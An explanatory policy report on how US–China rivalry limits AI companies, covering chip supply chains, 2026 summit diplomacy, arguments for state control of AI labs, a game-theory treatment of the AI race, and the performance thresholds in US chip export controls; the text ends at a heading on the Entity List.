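# How US–China rivalry limits what AI companies can do

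## The rivalry, the companies and the decisions at stake

The United States and China compete to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the outcome as a matter of national power. But private companies develop most of the technology. The rivalry limits their ordinary business, such as which chips a Californian designer may sell in Shanghai, where a Chinese lab may rent computers, and whose money a start-up may accept. AI companies must also follow laws that have little to do with the rivalry, such as US copyright law and Chinese censorship rules. A limit on an AI company may therefore not result from the rivalry, even if its sponsors mention the other country.

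An AI model learns from data by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers combine) can run the model on suitable machines. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes a model open-weight, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them cut a customer off. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to certain countries, persons or uses.

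### Five decisions

A firm's freedom of action is its power to decide five things for itself:

- What to build. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, designed a method called sparse attention that cuts the computing and memory a model needs.
- When to release it. A lab that has finished training a model can put it on sale at once or spend another two months testing it.
- Whom to serve. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, can fill an order from a Chinese internet company or turn it down.
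- Where to operate. Alibaba and Tencent, two Chinese technology groups, can open data centres at home or in South-East Asia.
- Whose money and labour to take. A start-up in San Francisco can accept an investment from a foreign fund and hire a researcher with a Chinese passport.

A limit on one company's decisions often changes another's. US export controls restrict whom Nvidia may serve, which has left Chinese labs short of compute. These labs have turned to designs that need less of it, although no American law dictates what DeepSeek, for example, builds. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) described this search for efficiency as largely a matter of necessity, but also attributed it to the labs' thinner funding, so the controls are only part of the cause.

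### The supply chain and who holds it

American firms, above all Nvidia, lead in designing the processors that train large models. Nvidia once held at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese designs had nearly 41 per cent, and Huawei accounted for about half of that, according to figures Chan cited from the research firm IDC. Individual Chinese chips are still well behind Nvidia's best. Huawei partly makes up the difference by wiring hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

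Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's most advanced processors and those of most other leading designers. China's contract manufacturers, SMIC and Hua Hong, struggle to make advanced chips in volume, which Chan named as China's main near-term bottleneck.

The cause lies in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories instead use older machines and print each fine layer in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the usable ones. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

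AI processors also need stacks of fast memory close beside them, because they sit idle when data arrives too slowly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all of the advanced kind. Chinese memory makers are trying to catch up.

The finished chips go into data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out as cloud services. The United States leads at this stage because its companies spend more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's figures, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American developers complain of a power shortage.

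American and Chinese labs both sell AI worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to closed models, while Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team publish the weights of many of their models. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, downloads of Chinese models have overtaken downloads of American ones. Some American companies use Chinese models too, including Airbnb, whose customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen.

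The United States and its partners thus control the stages of the supply chain that are hardest to replace, and Washington has applied the most pressure there. But it needs its partners' cooperation, since a ban on EUV machines works only with Dutch consent and a ban on advanced memory needs South Korea's. China has leverage at the start of the chain, in the rare earths and other minerals that electronics makers need. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May 2026 Beijing summit lists a Chinese promise to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium.

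### Why each capital treats AI as power

In Washington the argument is partly military and partly about staying ahead for its own sake. Chan considers export controls only a partial solution but told Congress that American technology must not support China's armed forces. Cyberattacks have become the most concrete worry. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, pointed out that two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had found security holes that experts had missed for decades. It expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. President Trump sees beating China as the main thing in the AI race, according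 to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Beijing's aims seem different from Washington's. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that raises output in factories, hospitals and government offices, and the security services want it for attack and defence. Policymakers are not pursuing artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at almost any mental task, although DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it. After American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC and Chinese buyers off from the best chips, self-sufficiency in semiconductors also became a national priority, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve it. If Chan is right, the two governments have somewhat different goals, but they need the same chips, and that is enough to put companies between them.

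### How far apart the models are

In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, though the best open-weight models are Chinese. In April, Chan put the lag at "several months or more", with the American lead extending from mathematics to long autonomous tasks. Such estimates are too rough to show whether the gap has narrowed or widened since. They also compare only released models, and the leading American labs have stronger ones that they have not released.

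The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in hardware. He has a policy to defend, but Chan's account of Chinese manufacturing also suggests a wide gap. Chinese labs nonetheless stay within months of the frontier. Chan's list of likely reasons includes more efficient models, smuggled chips, computers rented abroad, and distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another to copy its abilities. Chan did not say how much each contributes. This matters for policy because a tighter rule on chip sales would do little to stop distillation and nothing to stop Chinese engineers from catching up through their own work.

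### The agencies and laws

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is the main US body involved. It runs export controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For most of the two decades before that, the controls rested on emergency powers that presidents renewed each year. A company that wants to export first checks the item, destination, buyer and intended use against BIS's rules. If it needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which consults other departments before approving the application, refusing it or attaching conditions. The Act exempts these decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so companies have little recourse in court.

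Three Chinese authorities appear repeatedly in this report. The Ministry of Commerce licenses exports, including rare earths, under the Export Control Law of 2020 and can retaliate against foreign firms. The National Development and Reform Commission is the planning agency and is involved in five-year plans and large investments. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and is also an office of the Communist Party. Under 2023 rules, many AI services must go through its security assessment and registration before they open to the Chinese public. This gives it direct power over when companies can release those services, a power with no general equivalent in the United States.

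### Relations from 2017 to the end of 2026

- July 2017: China's cabinet publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- 2018 to 2020: The first Trump administration presses the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China and cuts Huawei off from TSMC.
- October 2022 and October 2023: The Biden administration restricts, then tightens, the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them.
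- April and May 2025: Trump imposes steep tariffs, and China retaliates with tariffs and controls on rare earths. In May the two sides step back. The United States drops its latest increases and suspends a 34 per cent tariff for 90 days while keeping 10 per cent, under terms in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) of that month.
- October 2025: Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Busan, South Korea, and agree a truce. China undertakes to lift its rare-earth controls in effect and to stop retaliating against American chip makers, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) of November.

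The two presidents then met three times in 2026, and AI went from a minor topic to a standing item in their talks. In Beijing in May they discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", Trump told reporters, according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. The White House list of results included aircraft, beef and soybeans but not AI. But China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

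At the Washington summit in September, both governments announced an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The two official versions match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list, in People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what either would have to report. Within about a week, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

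Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Of the topics under discussion, this was the closest to the companies' own work, since they hold the models and do much of the testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) includes Bessent's warning against illusions about the two countries' differences. After the meeting, he announced an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi asked for coordination on security risks and for AI that stays under human control, but does not mention military decisions or testing.

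None of this loosened the limits on companies. The Board of Trade that the presidents set up in May covers only "non-sensitive" goods, which can hardly include advanced chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to such chips, this time including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, and Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, as AsiaOne reported. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

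## The argument that rivalry requires state control of AI companies

People who want the state to control AI companies more tightly tend to reason from the rivalry in the same way, though few of them spell out every step:

1. Advanced AI could decide the balance of power between states.
2. Private companies build it.
3. The companies' interests differ from the state's. They may guard their secrets poorly, sell to the rival or refuse to work for the armed forces.
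4. The rival will exploit any gap that results.
5. The state must therefore restrain the companies, so that they do not strengthen the rival, and enlist them, so that their work strengthens the nation.

Hardly anyone disputes that private companies build the technology. The claim about the companies' interests matters most, because many executives accept the other claims but reach the opposite conclusion, that the government should support their companies and otherwise leave them alone.

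### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays from June 2024 about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he reasons from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly equal in numbers to the American-led coalition, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and stealth. He argues that if superintelligent systems did the military research, a lead of one to three years could be worth as much, and a lead of months might be enough. He thinks the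 leader could even find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

Others share the premise but propose different policies. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they argue that a great power would fear for its survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, so it would stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes. If they are right, the United States would provoke sabotage by racing to build superintelligence first.

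Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Allied countries would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then share the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or face a military strengthened by AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the Biden administration's thinking to ideas like these. President Trump put the premise more bluntly when he told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins at AI "wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). OpenAI takes a milder line in a paper on international security, calling AI "a distinct domain of geopolitical concern" alongside cybersecurity and outer space.

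Aschenbrenner also makes the most detailed case that companies cannot manage the technology alone. His chapter *The Project* gives three reasons:

- Security. Chinese spies could steal a lab's weights, and he doubts that any private company could stop a determined intelligence service. Real protection would mean strict vetting, constant monitoring and guarded premises.
- Command. He thinks it absurd to let a chief executive control a weapon comparable to a nuclear arsenal.
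- Safety. A lab that pauses for three months of tests may lose its place to a competitor, so labs would have to slow down together, which commercial pressure discourages.

He expects the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, probably through an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than outright nationalisation. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but also calls it the only sane option.

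Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could catch up by building faster and by stealing. China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. He estimated that Huawei's AI chip at the time was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. A US National Defense University paper (2025) also cites military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology serve its armed forces, and industrial-scale theft of intellectual property.

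### Why governments act through companies

A government that wants to cut off a rival usually has to work through companies, because it does not run the networks that carry money, data and goods. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* that large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than other points. Businesses use these hubs because they are efficient. A state with legal authority over a hub can make it report who deals with whom, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or make it stop serving an adversary, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as exploiting a position in a network for a bargaining advantage.

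Even when a hub is in the right location, the state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman's two case studies differ on this point. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could gather information and shut others out as long as they agreed. On the internet, Washington could gather information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions that could require companies to shut another country out.

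In 2019 Farrell and Newman had only anecdotal evidence that supply chains worked the same way, but the chip controls have since provided much more. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are hubs, and export licensing gives Washington the legal means to use those within its reach. Officials learn from licence applications who wants which chips and why, and they can block a sale by refusing the licence. Although the controls target China, they bind the company, which loses the sale, handles the paperwork and may face retaliation from Beijing.

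The theory also suggests limits to this power. Some hubs are under another government's jurisdiction, as ASML is in the Netherlands. Hubs can also lose their importance. The scholars Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose view Farrell and Newman were disputing, expected lopsided networks to even out over time as others filled the gaps. The chip industry partly supports both views. Chinese designers have won much of their home market, but Chinese factories still cannot buy EUV machines. Open-weight models are even harder to control because a downloaded copy works without any hub.

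### The security dilemma

A state that arms for its own safety can make its neighbour less safe. The neighbour then arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer, even if neither meant to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. A simple game with invented numbers shows how it could apply to AI. Each government chooses either to hold back and give its labs time for testing, or to race and press them for speed and military use. Each cell of the table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

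| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in either case, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

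Some changes to the numbers remove the race, and others only alter its form:

- *A smaller prize.* Suppose a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, because the other side soon copies its models or because it may lose control of a system it built in haste. Each side now prefers to hold back if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races. Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back then yields 3p on average, and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above one half, so trust decides the outcome.
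- *A smaller loss.* Return the prize to 4, but let the side that falls behind get 2 instead of 0, perhaps because its nuclear weapons still protect it. It would now rather stay behind than join a race, but each side still wants to be the one that leads. Only with both changes, the smaller prize and the smaller loss, does holding back pay whatever the other side does.
- *Detection and punishment.* Keep the original table and add a penalty of 2 for any racer that gets caught, with probability q. Racing now yields 4 − 2q or 1 − 2q, against 3 or 0 for holding back. Holding back is better in both cases once q is above one half. Inspectors could bring this about, and so could the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect.
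- *Shared danger.* Suppose a race between the two is so risky that each gets −1 instead of 1. Neither wants to join a race that the other has begun, but a lone racer still gets 4. Fear of an accident removes the race only if the danger also hangs over a lone racer.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could work because he thinks the game's prize is too large and either side could break out too easily. He would rather the US have a lead long enough to spend some of it on safety, and he contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month one. The present lead of some months is closer to the two-month lead he feared.

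The game treats each country as one player, which leaves out the companies. American labs also race one another, and the payoff table for two labs would look much like the one for two governments. A government can change the labs' payoffs by law, for example by requiring every lab to run the same tests before release. This argument does not depend on rivalry with China and is probably the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's case for state control.

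State control can also make the international race worse. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* criticises Anthropic for merging two claims: that advanced AI needs strong safety rules, and that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. The more dangerous American labs say their models are, the stronger Washington's case for keeping those models from China, and the more reason Beijing has to treat the labs as part of a national security project. In the game, this lowers each side's estimate of p. Transformer reports a small example from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the American AI Action Plan's opening declaration of a race for global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

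Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested using the American lead in AI to build an international body for the technology, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly including China. This could raise q.

### Invention, diffusion and the nuclear comparison

Whether a short lead could decide the balance of power depends partly on what makes a country powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that spreading a technology through the whole economy mattered more than inventing it. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and trained engineers to use them. A century later, Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory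 chips, but American businesses used computers more widely.

If AI follows the same pattern, a few months' lead at a frontier lab matters much less than the number of factories and hospitals that use AI well. The state would do better to train engineers than to take charge of OpenAI. Restricting whom AI companies can sell to would also do more harm, since each lost buyer may adopt a Chinese product. David Sacks, as the Trump White House's AI czar, defined winning in similar terms, as having the world run on American technology. That aim is hard to reconcile with keeping the technology from China, although both policies are justified by the same race.

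The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention. They have since put more weight on AI's power to transform society, but not on how fast it will do so. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and organisations to change more slowly.

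They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. This matters for Aschenbrenner's claim about months because it relies on AI speeding up its own development until a small lead becomes a large one. However, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, warns against dismissing the prospect of superintelligence, since some of the people who expect it are AI pioneers and others have impressive forecasting records. Kannegieter (2024) had objected that Aschenbrenner's timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Those assumptions still need it, though the assumption that AI will improve itself has become more plausible.

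Ding's history seems a better guide to economic strength than to espionage and cyberattack. An economy adopts a technology through millions of decisions, but an intelligence agency can gain from a model as soon as its staff can use it. According to the Cairo Review essay, the press reported in June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A lead of a few months could matter a good deal in espionage and cyberattack, even if it did little for national income.

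Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. AI chips are general computing products with huge numbers of civilian users, while nuclear weapons have no household use. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Nvidia profits from the sales, but China's National Development and Reform Commission, for its own reasons, has similarly compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

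Aschenbrenner fairly replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and governments still kept the weapons for themselves. A technology can have many peaceful uses and still give one army a decisive advantage. The comparison works less well when it comes to what a government can withhold. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay replying to Aschenbrenner, considers which hard step in AI development Washington could stop China from repeating. The software that turns a model into a working agent is a poor candidate, since a start-up with a few engineers built a good version in months. Advanced chips and very large data centres are much more like uranium in this respect. The nuclear comparison therefore supports controls on hardware better than controls on models.

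### Whose interests the companies serve

Companies have often gone against what Washington wanted. Nvidia has pressed to sell more chips to China. After its employees protested in 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

But many of the same companies have moved towards the state of their own accord. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025), an annual survey by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, records this shift. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November, and Google withdrew a similar promise in February 2025. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since defence contracts pay well and a friendly government can help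 with electricity, permits and regulation. Their interests therefore differ from the state's on particular points, such as sales to China or limits on use, and a government could deal with those one by one without taking general control.

The state's own interest is also unclear. The Biden administration tried to hold back Chinese AI by denying it chips. Some officials in the Trump administration want to keep American chips from China, while others want the whole world to buy them. Putting the government in charge of AI companies would not settle which of these policies serves the nation.

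Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, accept that AI matters for national security and that private interests can diverge from it, but they propose a different remedy. They want the government to own some data centres and models, hire its own experts and regulate the large AI companies like public utilities. They worry about the state becoming dependent on a few dominant companies, and cite Washington's long experience of paying consultants high rates for uneven work. Aschenbrenner admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

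### What China is trying to do

American warnings about China's intentions have a mixed record. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* quotes Eric Schmidt's forecast from November 2017 that China would catch up by 2020 and that by 2025 "they will be better than us." China has come close but is still behind. Also in 2017, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. Transformer, citing *The New Yorker*, reports that one official concluded this was a sales pitch.

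China's published plans fit Chan's view that its policymakers have other goals. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most detailed AI strategy, focuses on using AI across industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. Funding is also modest. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese lab, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, compared with the $13 billion Microsoft alone put into OpenAI.

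Plans can change, and Aschenbrenner's argument is about what the Communist Party will do once it takes AGI seriously. A published strategy would also leave out a secret programme, although one on the scale he imagines would be hard to hide. But China can benefit from leaks without seeking AGI. Smuggled chips and distillation help its companies sell better models, and its security services can use those models. This is enough to justify controls on specific leaks, but it does not show that both countries are racing to build AGI, as Aschenbrenner's case for a government project requires.

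### The race as a case against regulation

American companies have used the race with China to argue for less state control. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The AI Now Institute's chapter *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists later uses of the same argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. In a text in the record of a House hearing, the AI Now Institute (2025) accuses industry interests of "cynically" promoting the race to fend off antitrust law.

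The most prominent state-level case was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of powerful models to test them for safety. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he objected mainly that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the China argument worked.

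AI companies cite rivalry with China when they ask for government help as well as lighter rules. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, calls the race the industry's "shield against regulation".

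Sitaraman and Pascal set out the reasoning for leaving AI companies alone, which is that America needs its leading companies to stay ahead of China, so anything that restrains them helps China win. This reasoning assumes that the companies' interests are the same as the nation's. The argument for state control is otherwise the same but assumes that those interests differ. Evidence that they do, whether over chip sales or safety testing, therefore strengthens the case for state control and weakens the case for leaving companies alone.

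It is also unclear whether rules would make America lose its lead. The essay *Regulate or Compete?* argues that the lead is large enough, and the risks serious enough, to justify guardrails even if they slow innovation. That argument is harder to defend when the lead is only a matter of months. But many rules that companies have fought, such as privacy and antitrust law, do not directly delay model training, and the AI Now Institute argues that more competition would strengthen American technology.

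The companies' motives do not show that the race is imaginary. People on the other side have interests too. Soon after his essays appeared, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion. Transformer gets most of its money from a foundation that has also funded research groups behind the chip controls. The race has not been good for every company. Nvidia and Oracle, which sells cloud services, have both complained that export controls close off foreign markets.

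### Caused by the rivalry, or only citing it

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A sponsor's speech is therefore poor evidence of why a measure exists. It is better to ask whether the measure would exist without China, and whether its text or effect is aimed at China. The same questions apply to Chinese measures, with the United States as the rival.

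Nobody can observe a world without the rivalry, but if a government wanted a measure before the rivalry sharpened, or if countries outside it have similar laws, that would suggest the measure might have been adopted anyway. A rule's text and effect are easier to establish, by reading whom the rule names and finding out whom it burdens.

| Measure | Would it exist without the rivalry? | Does it aim at the rival? | Result |
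|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls of October 2022 | Almost certainly not | Yes, in its text | Caused by the rivalry |
| US "diffusion" rule of January 2025, which limited chip sales to many countries | Probably not | Partly in its text, and in its effect, by closing routes through third countries | Largely caused by the rivalry |
| US order of 2023 that developers of powerful models share safety-test results with the government | Probably, since the European Union adopted comparable duties | No | Mostly other causes |
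| China's 2023 registration rules for AI services | Yes, as Beijing censored the internet long before | No | Domestic control |
| OpenAI's proposal for looser copyright limits | Yes, since it would save the company money anyway | No | Only cites the rivalry |

Dates can help with the harder cases. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. David Sacks later said that DeepSeek's strong new model, R1, showed Trump had been right to revoke it, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies in a close race. But DeepSeek released R1 the day Trump signed the repeal, and the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous summer.

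## Chip export controls

US export controls require a company to get a licence to sell a chip in China if the chip exceeds a limit calculated from its speed and size. Nvidia can therefore work out whether a chip needs a licence, and it has repeatedly designed chips to fall just under the limit. The US government has changed the limit in response. Since 2025, it has also reversed its position several times on whether China should have the chips at all.

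The stated purpose of the controls is military. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), advanced chips and the models trained on them can improve weapons and surveillance systems, and China wants them in order to surpass American military power. The controls also cover civilian buyers, because an army and an internet company can use the same chip.

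### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so both formats give the same TPP. When the results differ, the highest one counts. The rules ignore sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and can double the speed, though chip makers often include it in the figures they advertise.

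The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. This measure stops a company from escaping the limit by cutting a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut an H100, its leading AI chip of 2022, into eight equal parts, each would have a TPP of only 1,979 but the same performance density as the whole chip.

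The rule of October 2022 did not yet use density. It required a licence for a chip that met two conditions together: a TPP of 4,800 or more, and an interconnect, the link through which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test, as the National Law Review reported, and introduced density. Since then the rules have caught a data-centre chip in any of four cases:

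- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92;
- a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

The law firm Baker McKenzie says the first two cases cover the most powerful data-centre chips and the other two cover weaker chips that could still train large models. For the weaker group, BIS created an exception that let a company export after giving notice, unless BIS objected. The rule does not cover chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres if their TPP is below 4,800, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

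TPP and density can be calculated from Nvidia's published specifications. The H100 performs 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and 1,979 trillion without it. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit. Its silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on silicon of the same size. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368 and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, so none of the four cases applies to it. If it had been 1.4 per cent faster, its TPP would have reached 2,400 and the third case would have applied.

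| Chip | TPP | Density | Interconnect (GB per second) | Caught in 2022? | Caught in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

### Designing to the limit

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had a slower interconnect. The slower interconnect is a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, though good engineers can partly work around it. Chinese companies could buy both chips until the 2023 rule restricted them. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia was by then working on new chips that would not trigger the restrictions. The H20 was the most important of these.

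The H20 calculates at less than a sixth of the H100's speed, which makes it a poor choice for training. But the 2023 rule set no limit on memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. To answer a question, a model must read its weights from memory for every word or part of a word it produces. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100's delivers 3,350, so a model with 70 gigabytes of weights can read them at most 57 times a second on an H20 and 48 times on an H100. The H100's faster arithmetic becomes an advantage when a chip serves many users at once, but the H20 was still far more useful for running models than one would expect from its TPP.

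The thresholds therefore affect what Nvidia builds as well as whom it sells to. The H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but does a fraction of the arithmetic, so it would make little commercial sense without the rule. Companies had asked BIS for simpler rules and more notice. BIS simplified some of the calculations but defended acting quickly, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips.

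### The Entity List

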